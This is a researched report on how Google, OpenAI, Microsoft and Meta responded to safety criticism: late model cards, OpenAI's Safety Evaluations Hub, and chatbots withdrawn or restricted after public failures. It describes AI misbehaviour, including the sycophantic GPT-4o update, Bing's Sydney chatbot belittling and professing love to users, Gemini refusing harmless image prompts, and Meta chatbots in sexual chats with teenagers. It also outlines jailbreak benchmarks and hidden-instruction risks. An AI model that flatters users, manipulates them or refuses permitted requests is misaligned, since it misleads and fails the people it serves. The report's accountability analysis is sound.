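Google again released a model in stages with Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced it on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Google first gave it to vetted cybersecurity defenders. This was the kind of limited release that Doshi had described in 2025, and the card was ready by the time the model reached general paying customers. The card would also be on time under the lawmakers' definition of deployment. The early users were not low-risk in every respect, because the programme gives them a version without the usual cyber guardrails, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Google also said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, the British institute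 had to wait until after the launch, though the American process may explain that difference better than the letter does.

The documents have also grown. With Gemini 3 Pro, Google published a separate report on its framework tests, in which it described how it models the ways an attacker might use the system and admitted that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain". In July 2026, however, Google DeepMind's framework page linked a full safety report only for Gemini 3 Pro, although Google had since released 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash.

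Google published a 14-page card and a 217-page safety report for Argon, by the blogger thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In the report, Google acknowledged that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching a key cyber level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed the alert threshold for that same level. Google attributed the extra detail to rapidly advancing capabilities, which it said call for more transparency, and not to its critics. thezvi welcomed the length but found many of the scores impossible to interpret. He also accused Google of changing which older model it compared Argon with so that Argon always came out ahead.

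Google has been less consistent about naming testers. In a December 2025 post about its partnership with the British institute, Google DeepMind (2025) listed Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who test its models, including Gemini 3. But a reader of thezvi's review of the Gemini 3 documents complained that they still didn't name the testing organisations. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent external testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation.

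Google still uses the "experimental" defence. Its list of cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which preceded 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind says in a footnote that it released that model only as an experimental one. The strength of the case for improvement depends partly on whether one accepts this defence. Of the seven models in the table, only the first had a late card, and if one late card fell at random among seven releases, it would come first one time in seven, or about 14%. If the missing card for Gemini 2.0 Pro also counts as a lapse, the first two of eight models had lapses and the other six did not, which would happen by chance one time in 28, or about 4%. Both figures make the evidence for improvement look stronger than it is, because the count starts with the lapse that set off the criticism.

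## OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub after GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before Google published its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and appears never to have published a card for GPT-4.1. A month after the release, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores for GPT-4.1 and several other models. The Hub gave critics some of the information a card would have included, but no results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

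### A release with no safety document

OpenAI had already been late with a system card that year. It released Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025 and published the card about three weeks later. The card was thorough, though, with sections on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, hacking, persuasion, the model's ability to act on its own, and risks specific to the tool, such as malicious instructions hidden in the web pages it reads.

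OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in three sizes on 14 April 2025. People could use it only through OpenAI's API, the interface that lets developers build a model into their own software, and not in ChatGPT (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). The launch page gave many measurements of what the model could do. For example, paid graders preferred its websites to those of the older GPT-4o 80% of the time. The blogger thezvi found no statement from OpenAI about the model's safety (2025, *GPT-4.1 is a mini upgrade*). OpenAI said there was no safety report because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

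thezvi thought the model added very little risk, given what companies had already released, and assumed that OpenAI's safety testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini, two stronger models due that week. But he could only assume that OpenAI had applied its usual safeguards. He disliked the precedent, and said that even one sentence confirming that GPT-4.1 had passed the normal tests would have been something.

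Almost immediately after the release, Jan Betley, an outside researcher who studies emergent misalignment, reported that GPT-4.1 was much more prone to it than GPT-4o. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. A standard system card might well have missed the problem, since it appears only after fine-tuning (further training on new examples). OpenAI also relaxed its rules on fine-tuned models when it revised its Preparedness Framework the day after the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

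### What the Hub measured

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) opened on 14 May, a month after GPT-4.1 came out. It covered models from GPT-4.1 through GPT-4.5, according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. The hub reported results from four families of tests, all on text.

The disallowed content tests check whether a model refuses requests that break OpenAI's rules, such as requests for hateful material or advice on committing crimes. A separate program measures the share of answers that were not unsafe and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse. The second score matters because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first. OpenAI used a standard set of requests and a harder "challenge" set.

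Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks that its human testers had collected and with StrongReject, an academic benchmark of common attacks. The StrongReject score counts only the most successful 10% of attack techniques for each prompt, so it approximates the worst case. This is sensible because an attacker will keep using whichever technique works.

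OpenAI tested for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) with SimpleQA, a set of 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, which asks about real people. It reported how often each model was right and how often it made something up. The models could not browse the web during these tests, so the scores probably overstate the errors of a product with web access.

The last family tests the instruction hierarchy, OpenAI's ranking of whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict. System messages come first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's. In one test, described in the tutorial *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, the model must act as a mathematics tutor without giving away the answer, however the student tries to trick it.

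Some of the launch scores were much more informative than others. eWeek reported scores of about 0.99 out of 1 for refusing harmful requests. Scores that high barely separate one model from another, and in the *GPT-5 System Card* three months later, OpenAI called the standard test saturated and planned to drop it. Scores for handling conflicts between developers and users ranged from 0.15 to 0.77, which is useful to anyone building a product on these models. OpenAI's decision to publish these unflattering figures counts against dismissing the Hub as pure publicity.

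However, OpenAI chose what went on the page and did not explain how it chose. It described the contents as a "snapshot" and a "subset" of its safety tests.

### What a system card would have added

The table compares the Hub at its launch with two of OpenAI's cards, the Deep Research card and *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026). OpenAI published the second for a routine update to ChatGPT's models, so it is a fair guide to what a card for a smaller release can contain.

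| Subject | Hub, May 2025 | Deep Research card, February 2025 | GPT-5.6 update card, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | Yes | Yes | Yes, with extra tests for users under 18 |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | No separate section | Yes |
| Hallucinations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflicting instructions | Yes | Only hidden malicious instructions | Only hidden malicious instructions |
| Biological and chemical threats | No | Yes | Yes |
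| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting alone, or improving AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Yes | Yes |
| New scores after launch | Promised | No | No |

The Hub covered everyday misuse well but included no tests of dangerous capabilities, the subject of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI acknowledged this limit and told readers to consider the scores alongside its system cards and its assessments under the framework. That was reasonable advice for most of the models on the page, but GPT-4.1 had no system card.

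The missing results would probably have been reassuring. OpenAI published a card for o3 and o4-mini in the same week as GPT-4.1, reporting that neither model reached its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or AI self-improvement. GPT-4.1 was weaker at reasoning, scoring 5.5% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, compared with 11% for the older o3-mini. But readers had to infer this from other models' results and could not tell whether OpenAI had run the tests on GPT-4.1.

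A later outside check did not fill the gap either. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, including GPT-4.1. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* lists the subjects as instruction hierarchy, jailbreaks, hallucinations and deceptive behaviour, the first three of which were already on the Hub.

The Hub had one advantage over a card, which gives results at launch and then goes out of date. A page that OpenAI kept updating, with the same tests for every model, would let readers compare models over time. Its cards make such comparisons difficult. In the August 2026 card, for example, OpenAI warned readers generally not to compare the new scores with those in earlier cards, because the tests and graders keep changing.

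### Hours after a news story

On the morning the Hub appeared, CNBC had reported that industry experts worried about safety said leading AI companies were putting products ahead of research. CNBC had contacted OpenAI "well before" publishing the story, according to its follow-up, which NBC Miami carried as *OpenAI will show how models do on hallucination tests and 'illicit advice'*. So OpenAI knew criticism was coming and could have prepared a response.

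OpenAI probably had time to put the Hub together in response to a reporter. Building a testing programme takes months, but OpenAI said the tests on the Hub were the ones it already used in its system cards, so most of the work was putting existing results on one page. A hurried response is therefore more plausible here than it would be for a delayed launch or a new team.

The same follow-up also shows why the timing is weak evidence. CNBC's story had named Meta too, and Meta that same Wednesday announced a dataset for discovering molecules and joint research with a hospital. Meta is very unlikely to have done this research in response to CNBC's inquiry. Large companies make announcements so often that some will fall on the same day as bad press.

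By the time OpenAI launched the Hub, critics had complained about GPT-4.1 for a month, and in late April the company had withdrawn a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It had also faced complaints that it ran its dangerous-capability tests on near-final versions of an earlier model, o1, and not on the version it released. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the later changes were too small to need new tests, but admitted that the company had missed a chance to explain the difference more clearly. OpenAI described the Hub as part of an effort to "communicate more proactively about safety", which sounds like a response to such complaints.

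Criticism in general probably helped to produce the Hub, and the CNBC story may have determined its launch date. But OpenAI had publicly declined to write a system card for GPT-4.1, and it did not reverse that decision. Some of the press treated the Hub as equivalent to a card. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* called the Hub "an important step" and, in its headline, a "safety report", which is another name for the system card that OpenAI had not published.

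### How long the Hub lasted

OpenAI promised to update the Hub "periodically" but set no interval. In October 2025, *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) still listed the Hub among the company's safety measures. The tutorial mentioned above, online in February 2026, describes newer tests than those at launch, including one built on longer conversations. OpenAI therefore kept the Hub online for at least nine months and updated it at least once.

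By September 2026 OpenAI's main safety page was directing readers to a different site, the deployment safety hub, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company web pages. The deployment safety hub collects system cards. The original Hub may still have been online, but nine months of known upkeep is too little to call it a durable remedy.

OpenAI has been more consistent in publishing system cards. It published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March 2026, the day it released the model. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for a model meant for everyday chat, followed in May. By late November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site listed documents for two October updates to GPT-6 Luna and a card for a program that detects images of child sexual abuse. If OpenAI had followed this practice in April 2025, GPT-4.1 would have had a card.

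These documents are sometimes late or narrow. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published the *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card* later that month. A *Technical Report* (2025) from October on two models that only classify content covers much the same four families of tests as the Hub. The Hub's tests seem to have become a rough minimum for minor models.

The August 2026 update card shows how much more a company can report on a minor release than the Hub, whose format had room for scores but not for explanations of this sort. OpenAI treated both updated models as High risk in biology and hacking, after each exceeded the warning level on three of four biology tests. It also reported that one of them did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, although OpenAI had seen no such decline in trials with real users.

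Criticism of GPT-4.1 is only one possible cause. The European and Californian disclosure rules that may have helped Google publish on time also apply to OpenAI. In addition, OpenAI's models have become more dangerous by its own measures. When even the everyday version of ChatGPT is High risk for biology, OpenAI's own framework requires the company to assess and safeguard it, and writing up the results takes little extra work.

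### What "not a frontier model" can excuse

OpenAI's reason for not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 is defensible if the "current" frontier in the White House commitments means the frontier on the day of a model's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's own reasoning models were ahead of GPT-4.1 by then, so it would have been exempt. If "current" means July 2023, when OpenAI made the commitments, it should have published a report.

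But OpenAI had applied a different standard a few weeks earlier. In February 2025 it published the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, although it had found no significant increase in risk over existing models. Willison reports that GPT-4.1, which was released without a system card, scored higher than GPT-4.5 on coding tests.

Using power as the only test is also a problem because, as thezvi pointed out, a cheaper or faster model can make some kinds of misuse practical or profitable for the first time. GPT-4.1 mini offered most of the full model's ability at a fifth of the price. A definition based on the best available model ignores this and leaves each company to decide which of its models count. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Goldman and Kahn that companies were using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of recent, powerful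 models.

OpenAI later released its strongest systems without their own system cards. These were the "Pro" versions of its models, which appear to run the same model several times in parallel and combine or choose among the answers. When OpenAI released o3-pro in 2025, it referred readers to the o3 card because the two used the same underlying model. GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, also had no cards of their own.

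In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author describe accidentally spending $6,000 testing GPT-5.2 Pro on biology questions instead of the ordinary version. They noticed how well Pro did and found no published safety results to compare with their own. They later corrected the post to say that others had raised the issue before and that Pro was probably not a separate model. They also thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's misuse safeguards cover it too.

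The same-model argument is better than the frontier argument, since the o3 and GPT-5.4 cards describe most of what a user of the Pro version gets. But OpenAI has recognised that this argument has a limit. In the GPT-5 card, it called its results for the ordinary version "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat most of the tests. It did run the biology tests on the Pro version, because the extra computing can raise scores and the model was already close to the High threshold.

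Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected to the lack of a system card for o3-pro. He argued that the term "system card" exists because the model isn't the only thing that matters, and that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the time, it should just say so. OpenAI did say so for GPT-5's Pro version, but gave no explicit reason with GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

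## Products withdrawn after viral failures

Companies respond much faster to a product that fails in public than to complaints about missing documents. Google took 22 days to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Microsoft took less than a day to switch off a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages.

Withdrawing a product stops the failure but does not correct its cause or change how the company tests its next product. Outsiders can see that the product is gone, but they usually have to take the company's word on whether it fixed the cause or changed its testing.

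| Product | What the company did | Time since launch | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Took it offline | Under 24 hours | Tay itself, by accident, a week after launch |
| Meta's Galactica demo, November 2022 | Paused it | Three days | A different model, Llama, for approved applicants in February 2023 |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Limited the length of chats | About ten days | Longer chats, in steps, within days |
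| Google's Gemini images of people, February 2024 | Paused them | About three weeks | A new version for paying users in August 2024 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Restored the previous version | Three days | A less flattering model, GPT-5, in August 2025 |

### Tay and Galactica

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search unit launched Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Users quickly got it to post racist and sexist messages. Microsoft at first described Tay as a learning project, some of whose responses were "inappropriate". *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that by Friday Peter Lee, the head of research, was "deeply sorry". Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate "malicious intent", which put much of the blame on users. On 30 March it put Tay back on Twitter by mistake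 while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down again.

Meta's Galactica was a language model for science, trained on data that included 48 million papers. Users of the public demo got it to describe land squids and to name 29 as the highest prime number. Its filter blocked articles about naked mole rats but let through instructions for making a bomb, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). On 17 November 2022 the team thanked people for their feedback and paused the demo. Anyone could still use the model's code, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*.

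Meta's explanations came a year later and differ slightly. Joelle Pineau, its vice president of AI research, said in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) that Galactica was a research project and that Meta had "probably misjudged" what people would expect of it. Ross Taylor, who led the project, said more bluntly, in remarks that Willison (2023) reproduced, that his overstretched team of eight had released the demo "without checks", although it knew what critics might say. Pineau's account suggests that Meta should have presented Galactica differently, while Taylor's suggests that Meta should have tested it.

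Meta's changes fit Pineau's account better. Researchers had to fill in a form to get its next model, Llama, which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, attributed to the "vitriol" over Galactica. Pineau added that Meta had learned to publish a guide to responsible use. The form restricts access and the guide informs users, but neither measure tests the model. Somebody leaked Llama online about a week after its release, so people could then get it without filling in the form.

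### Bing's shorter conversations

Microsoft released its new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to a limited group of users in February 2023. In a long conversation with *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it loved him and told him he was unhappily married. The evening before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published a post on the first week's use, *The new Bing & Edge*. Microsoft attributed unwanted responses to chats of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering, and to the model's tendency to copy the user's tone.

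A day after the column, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 a day. In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that most people found their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more. The limit therefore prevented the kind of conversation that had gone wrong while inconveniencing few users, but it did not change the model.

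Microsoft began to relax the limit within days. It allowed 100 exchanges a day by 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), and 20 per chat by the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023). Twenty is more than the 15 at which Microsoft had first reported trouble. Microsoft may have improved the model in those six weeks. It had also added a setting for the chatbot's tone, and a vice president said the company had tested the final increase. But it published no results, so outsiders could not tell whether the chatbot had been fixed or had only dropped out of the news.

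### Gemini's images of people

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people (Gizmodo, *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*, 2024). Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February. SiliconANGLE (2024) dates the criticism to the same week.

Google explained the cause the next day, more precisely than Microsoft or Meta had. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not return people of only one ethnicity, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts. Part of the failure therefore came from trying to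 avoid another well-known fault of image generators.

Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised "extensive testing" before the feature returned. Six months later, in August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that paying users would be the first able to generate images of people, in English only, and that it had improved its evaluation sets and red-teaming. The new version did not support photorealistic images of identifiable people or any images of minors. Google gave no test results, but the six-month absence is better evidence of a real correction than the announcement, because Google went without a feature it wanted to sell.

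Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries it puts above search results, in the United States in May 2024. Soon afterwards, they included advice to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. Google did not withdraw the product but made more than a dozen technical changes, such as limiting the use of satire and forum posts, as it explained in its blog post *AI Overviews*. It said it had tested the product "extensively" before launch, but that nothing compared with having millions of people use it.

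### Why the companies acted so fast

These failures were visible to anyone. Anybody could type a question into Galactica and post a picture of the answer, whereas critics of a missing model card have to explain why the document matters. The failures also embarrassed the companies themselves. A historically absurd picture does little lasting damage to the person who asked for it but considerable damage to a company that sells accurate information.

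Withdrawing most of these products also cost the companies little. Tay was an experiment, the Galactica demo earned nothing, and images of people were one feature of Gemini. Companies withdrew less of the products that mattered more to their business. Microsoft, which was using Bing to challenge Google in search, shortened the chats, and Google corrected AI Overviews while hundreds of millions of people went on using its search engine. Google may also have had less reason to withdraw AI Overviews, since it reported finding harmful or otherwise prohibited content in fewer than one in 7 million of the queries that produced an overview. But the pattern fits the argument of Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant cited in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’* (Matsakis, 2023), that it is hopeless to expect companies to make large financial sacrifices that the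 law does not require.

Public attention is easier to credit for these remedies than for Google's model cards, because no company launches a product planning to withdraw it three days later. A company might still have acted on its own monitoring, without any outcry. Bing offers an unusual check on that possibility, because a user complained almost three months before Roose's column. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an early version of the new Bing. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not independently verify Gupta's messages but found them similar to Roose's.

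The Microsoft representative who answered on the forum did not seem to know what the complaint was about. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Bing, later said that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft made no visible change after one user reported the behaviour on a forum, but it limited the chatbot within a day of a newspaper reporting similar behaviour. This is only one comparison, and the two versions of the chatbot were not identical, but it suggests that publicity had more effect than the complaint itself.

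### From Tay to Bing

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, called Tay a catalysing event and said the company then had to solve such problems "to avoid making similar sort of mistakes again". Microsoft later adopted a set of AI principles, and in 2022 its Office of Responsible AI published a 27-page document on how to apply them. Brad Smith, the company's president, said that before the new Bing came out, researchers and policy experts studied its possible harms and built new ways to measure them. Microsoft also gave Bing to a limited group first, whereas Tay had posted in public from its first day.

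Microsoft's preparation had changed a good deal, and the failure was less severe because Bing's worst messages appeared in private chats, not on a public feed. Still, a second Microsoft chatbot had become abusive when users provoked it. Scott told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". That is a fair point about labs, but Microsoft had been testing versions of Sydney on real users in India since late 2020, and at least one of those users had already reported the problem. Microsoft lacked a way for complaints to reach the people who could act on them.

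Other companies' learning was similarly uneven. Six years after Tay, Meta released Galactica without checks. Two weeks after Meta paused it, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also produced confident falsehoods, although OpenAI warned of this in its announcement. Within two months, an estimated 100 million people were using ChatGPT. A rival deciding whether to hold back a flawed chatbot could reasonably have concluded that Meta's mistake was to back down, which is the opposite of general deterrence. xAI has since changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok more than once after it produced offensive output.

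### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI had better reason than most to learn from Bing, since the chatbot ran on its technology. The episode started a discussion inside the company about models that might manipulate people, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The *New York Times* investigation was based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

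On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, for all users. Users immediately complained that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with them whatever they said. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), published on 2 May.

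In the later stages of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more of the high-scoring kind. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI combined this with several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, and concluded that together they had weakened the main score that had been keeping flattery in check. Users tend to like being agreed with. (Bing had copied its users' tone, and Tay was supposed to learn from its conversations, so in all three cases users pulled the chatbot away from what its developer intended, though by different routes.)

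OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The new version did well on the company's standard test questions, and the small group of users in a trial preferred it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its own published rules for ChatGPT discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

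OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to its excessive validation of users and had set up an internal messaging channel to discuss sycophancy. Users in the trial had also been more likely to come back every day, a measure that mattered a great deal to ChatGPT's managers.

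OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. These are the most specific changes to testing that any of these companies announced, and they address the faulty decision to release the model as well as the model itself.

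The rollback was only a partial repair, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody can assign all these cases to one version of the model. OpenAI took only days to withdraw the version that people were mocking online, but these cases were private and mostly unknown until reporters or lawyers found them.

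GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems but still poor at detecting harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Microsoft had blamed long chats for Bing's behaviour two and a half years earlier. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

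For more than a year, OpenAI has kept its promise to describe smaller updates, as its August 2026 card for two routine ChatGPT updates shows. The card also reports a poor self-harm result that did not stop the release, which raises a question about OpenAI's promise to block launches. As in April 2025, the company went ahead after weighing a warning from its own tests against reassuring results from users, although the later user trials apparently looked for the harm itself and not for what users liked.

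## Meta's rewritten chatbot rules

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta had deleted the worst of the rule before the story appeared. Outsiders could read part of the rule, whereas when Bing and ChatGPT gave bad answers, they had to rely on the companies to explain the causes.

Deleting a passage changes the written rule but does not by itself change the behaviour of chatbots Meta had already trained, or the process that approved the rule. A critic might want Meta to change all three, but outsiders know much more about the rule than about the behaviour or the process.

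### What the document allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. Meta used it to tell staff and contractors which answers to accept when building and training its assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the Reuters story, republished by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

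One passage permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though the document prohibited them from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It also stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". That caveat is reasonable, since such documents define what a company will tolerate, but a contractor who followed this passage would have left a romantic conversation with a child uncorrected.

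After Reuters sent Meta questions in early August, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was genuine. He called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", said those policies already prohibited content that sexualises children, and acknowledged that Meta had enforced them inconsistently.

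The evidence that outside pressure caused the deletion is unusually good. Three departments had approved the rule, and Meta said it removed the passages after receiving the questions. But Stone also said Meta was revising the document, so a revision may already have been under way. The only pressure was the prospect of bad publicity, since nobody outside Meta and Reuters had yet complained about the document.

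Meta did not revise other passages that Reuters had asked about. It did not comment on rules that let a chatbot write a racist argument on request, or a false story about a real person if it labelled the story untrue. The rule on labelled falsehoods is defensible, since satire needs something like it. The rule allowing racist arguments is harder to explain, and it puzzled Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech. She noted that a platform that produces such material is in a different position from one that lets a user post it. Meta seems to have revised the rules that would cause the most outrage before reviewing the rest.

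Meta also declined to release the new text. *Leaked Meta AI rules show chatbots were allowed to have romantic chats* (Bellan, 2025) reports that the company blamed stray notes and annotations in the document, and that the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, would not take Meta's word that the problem was fixed.

### Why earlier warnings had less effect

Meta had heard similar complaints for almost two years. In September 2023, Senator Ed Markey asked the company to keep minors away from its chatbots. In a second letter, Markey (2025) complained that Meta had ignored him. According to Common Dreams, the children's advocacy group ParentsTogether Action issued an advisory about Meta's chatbot four months before the Reuters story.

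The most serious warning came from the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2025. Its testers posed as users aged 13 to 17 in hundreds of conversations with Meta's chatbots, and some of the conversations turned sexual. According to eMarketer's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, Meta replied that the testing was "so manufactured it's hypothetical" and that sexual content made up 0.02% of the chatbots' responses to under-18s over 30 days.

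That is one response in 5,000. A teenager who received 100 responses a week would see about one a year if such content were spread evenly, but it surely was not, because only a minority of teenagers will steer a chatbot towards sex. Meta's figure and the newspaper's tests could both be accurate, since the figure measured how often such content appeared across all conversations and the tests measured what the chatbots would do when pushed. Filters exist largely for users who push chatbots in this way.

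Meta dismissed the tests, but within days it blocked accounts registered to minors from opening AI Studio, the service where people create and find chatbots. 404 Media confirmed this by trying several such accounts. The passage on romantic conversations, however, was still in the standards in August.

The document itself probably mattered more than publicity, which cannot explain the difference alone because a national newspaper had reported the behaviour in April. Meta could call a tester's conversations artificial, but it could hardly say that about rules its own lawyers had approved, and readers could judge the rules without trusting anyone's test methods. It was also much easier for Meta to delete a few lines than to keep minors away from the chatbots, which Markey had asked it to do.

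Another difference was that Jeff Horwitz, who reported the story, published a second article the same day, about a man with a cognitive impairment who died while travelling to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*). The second article may have intensified the reaction afterwards. It is less clear that it affected the deletion, which came before either article was published, though Meta presumably knew that both were coming. The earlier complaints may also have weakened Meta's resistance, and the same document might have had less effect in 2023.

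### Limits on teenagers' chats

On 29 August Meta announced that it would train its chatbots not to engage with teenagers on self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or potentially inappropriate romance, according to Zeff (2025), in *Meta updates chatbot rules to avoid inappropriate topics with teen users*. It would also limit teenagers to characters meant for education and creativity. Meta's spokesperson Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and admitted that the previous guidelines had been inadequate, The Decoder (2025) reported. Stone had conceded less, defending Meta's policies and blaming errors in one document.

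Besides the Reuters story, another likely cause was an assessment of Meta AI that Common Sense Media (2025) published the day before Meta's announcement. Its main findings included failures on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders, which are three of the four subjects Meta restricted, whereas the deleted passages concerned only romance. Meta could not have carried out new training in a day, so it may have seen the findings in advance or already been working on these subjects.

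In September, *Business Insider* obtained guidelines that Meta's contractors were reportedly using. They were much stricter than the old ones. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* lists the main prohibitions: romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one, advice to minors about intimate physical contact, and anything that enables or encourages child sexual abuse. Chatbots could still discuss abuse as a subject, which is sensible because a child who has suffered it may need to ask about it.

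The new wording therefore addressed the lapse. But the public learned of it only from an excerpt in another leak. Meta could have loosened the guidelines since then without outsiders noticing, so it is impossible to say whether the rule has lasted the year that durable remediation requires.

In October, Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, promised in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to block their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, either entirely or one character at a time, and see which topics came up. Parents would not be able to switch off the Meta AI assistant or read whole conversations (Fortune, 2025). Mosseri and Wang also said Meta's protections were inspired by film ratings for ages 13 and over. In April 2026, after an agreement with the MPA, the American film industry's association, Meta added a note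 saying that it had not worked with the association on the settings and that the association neither rates nor endorses them.

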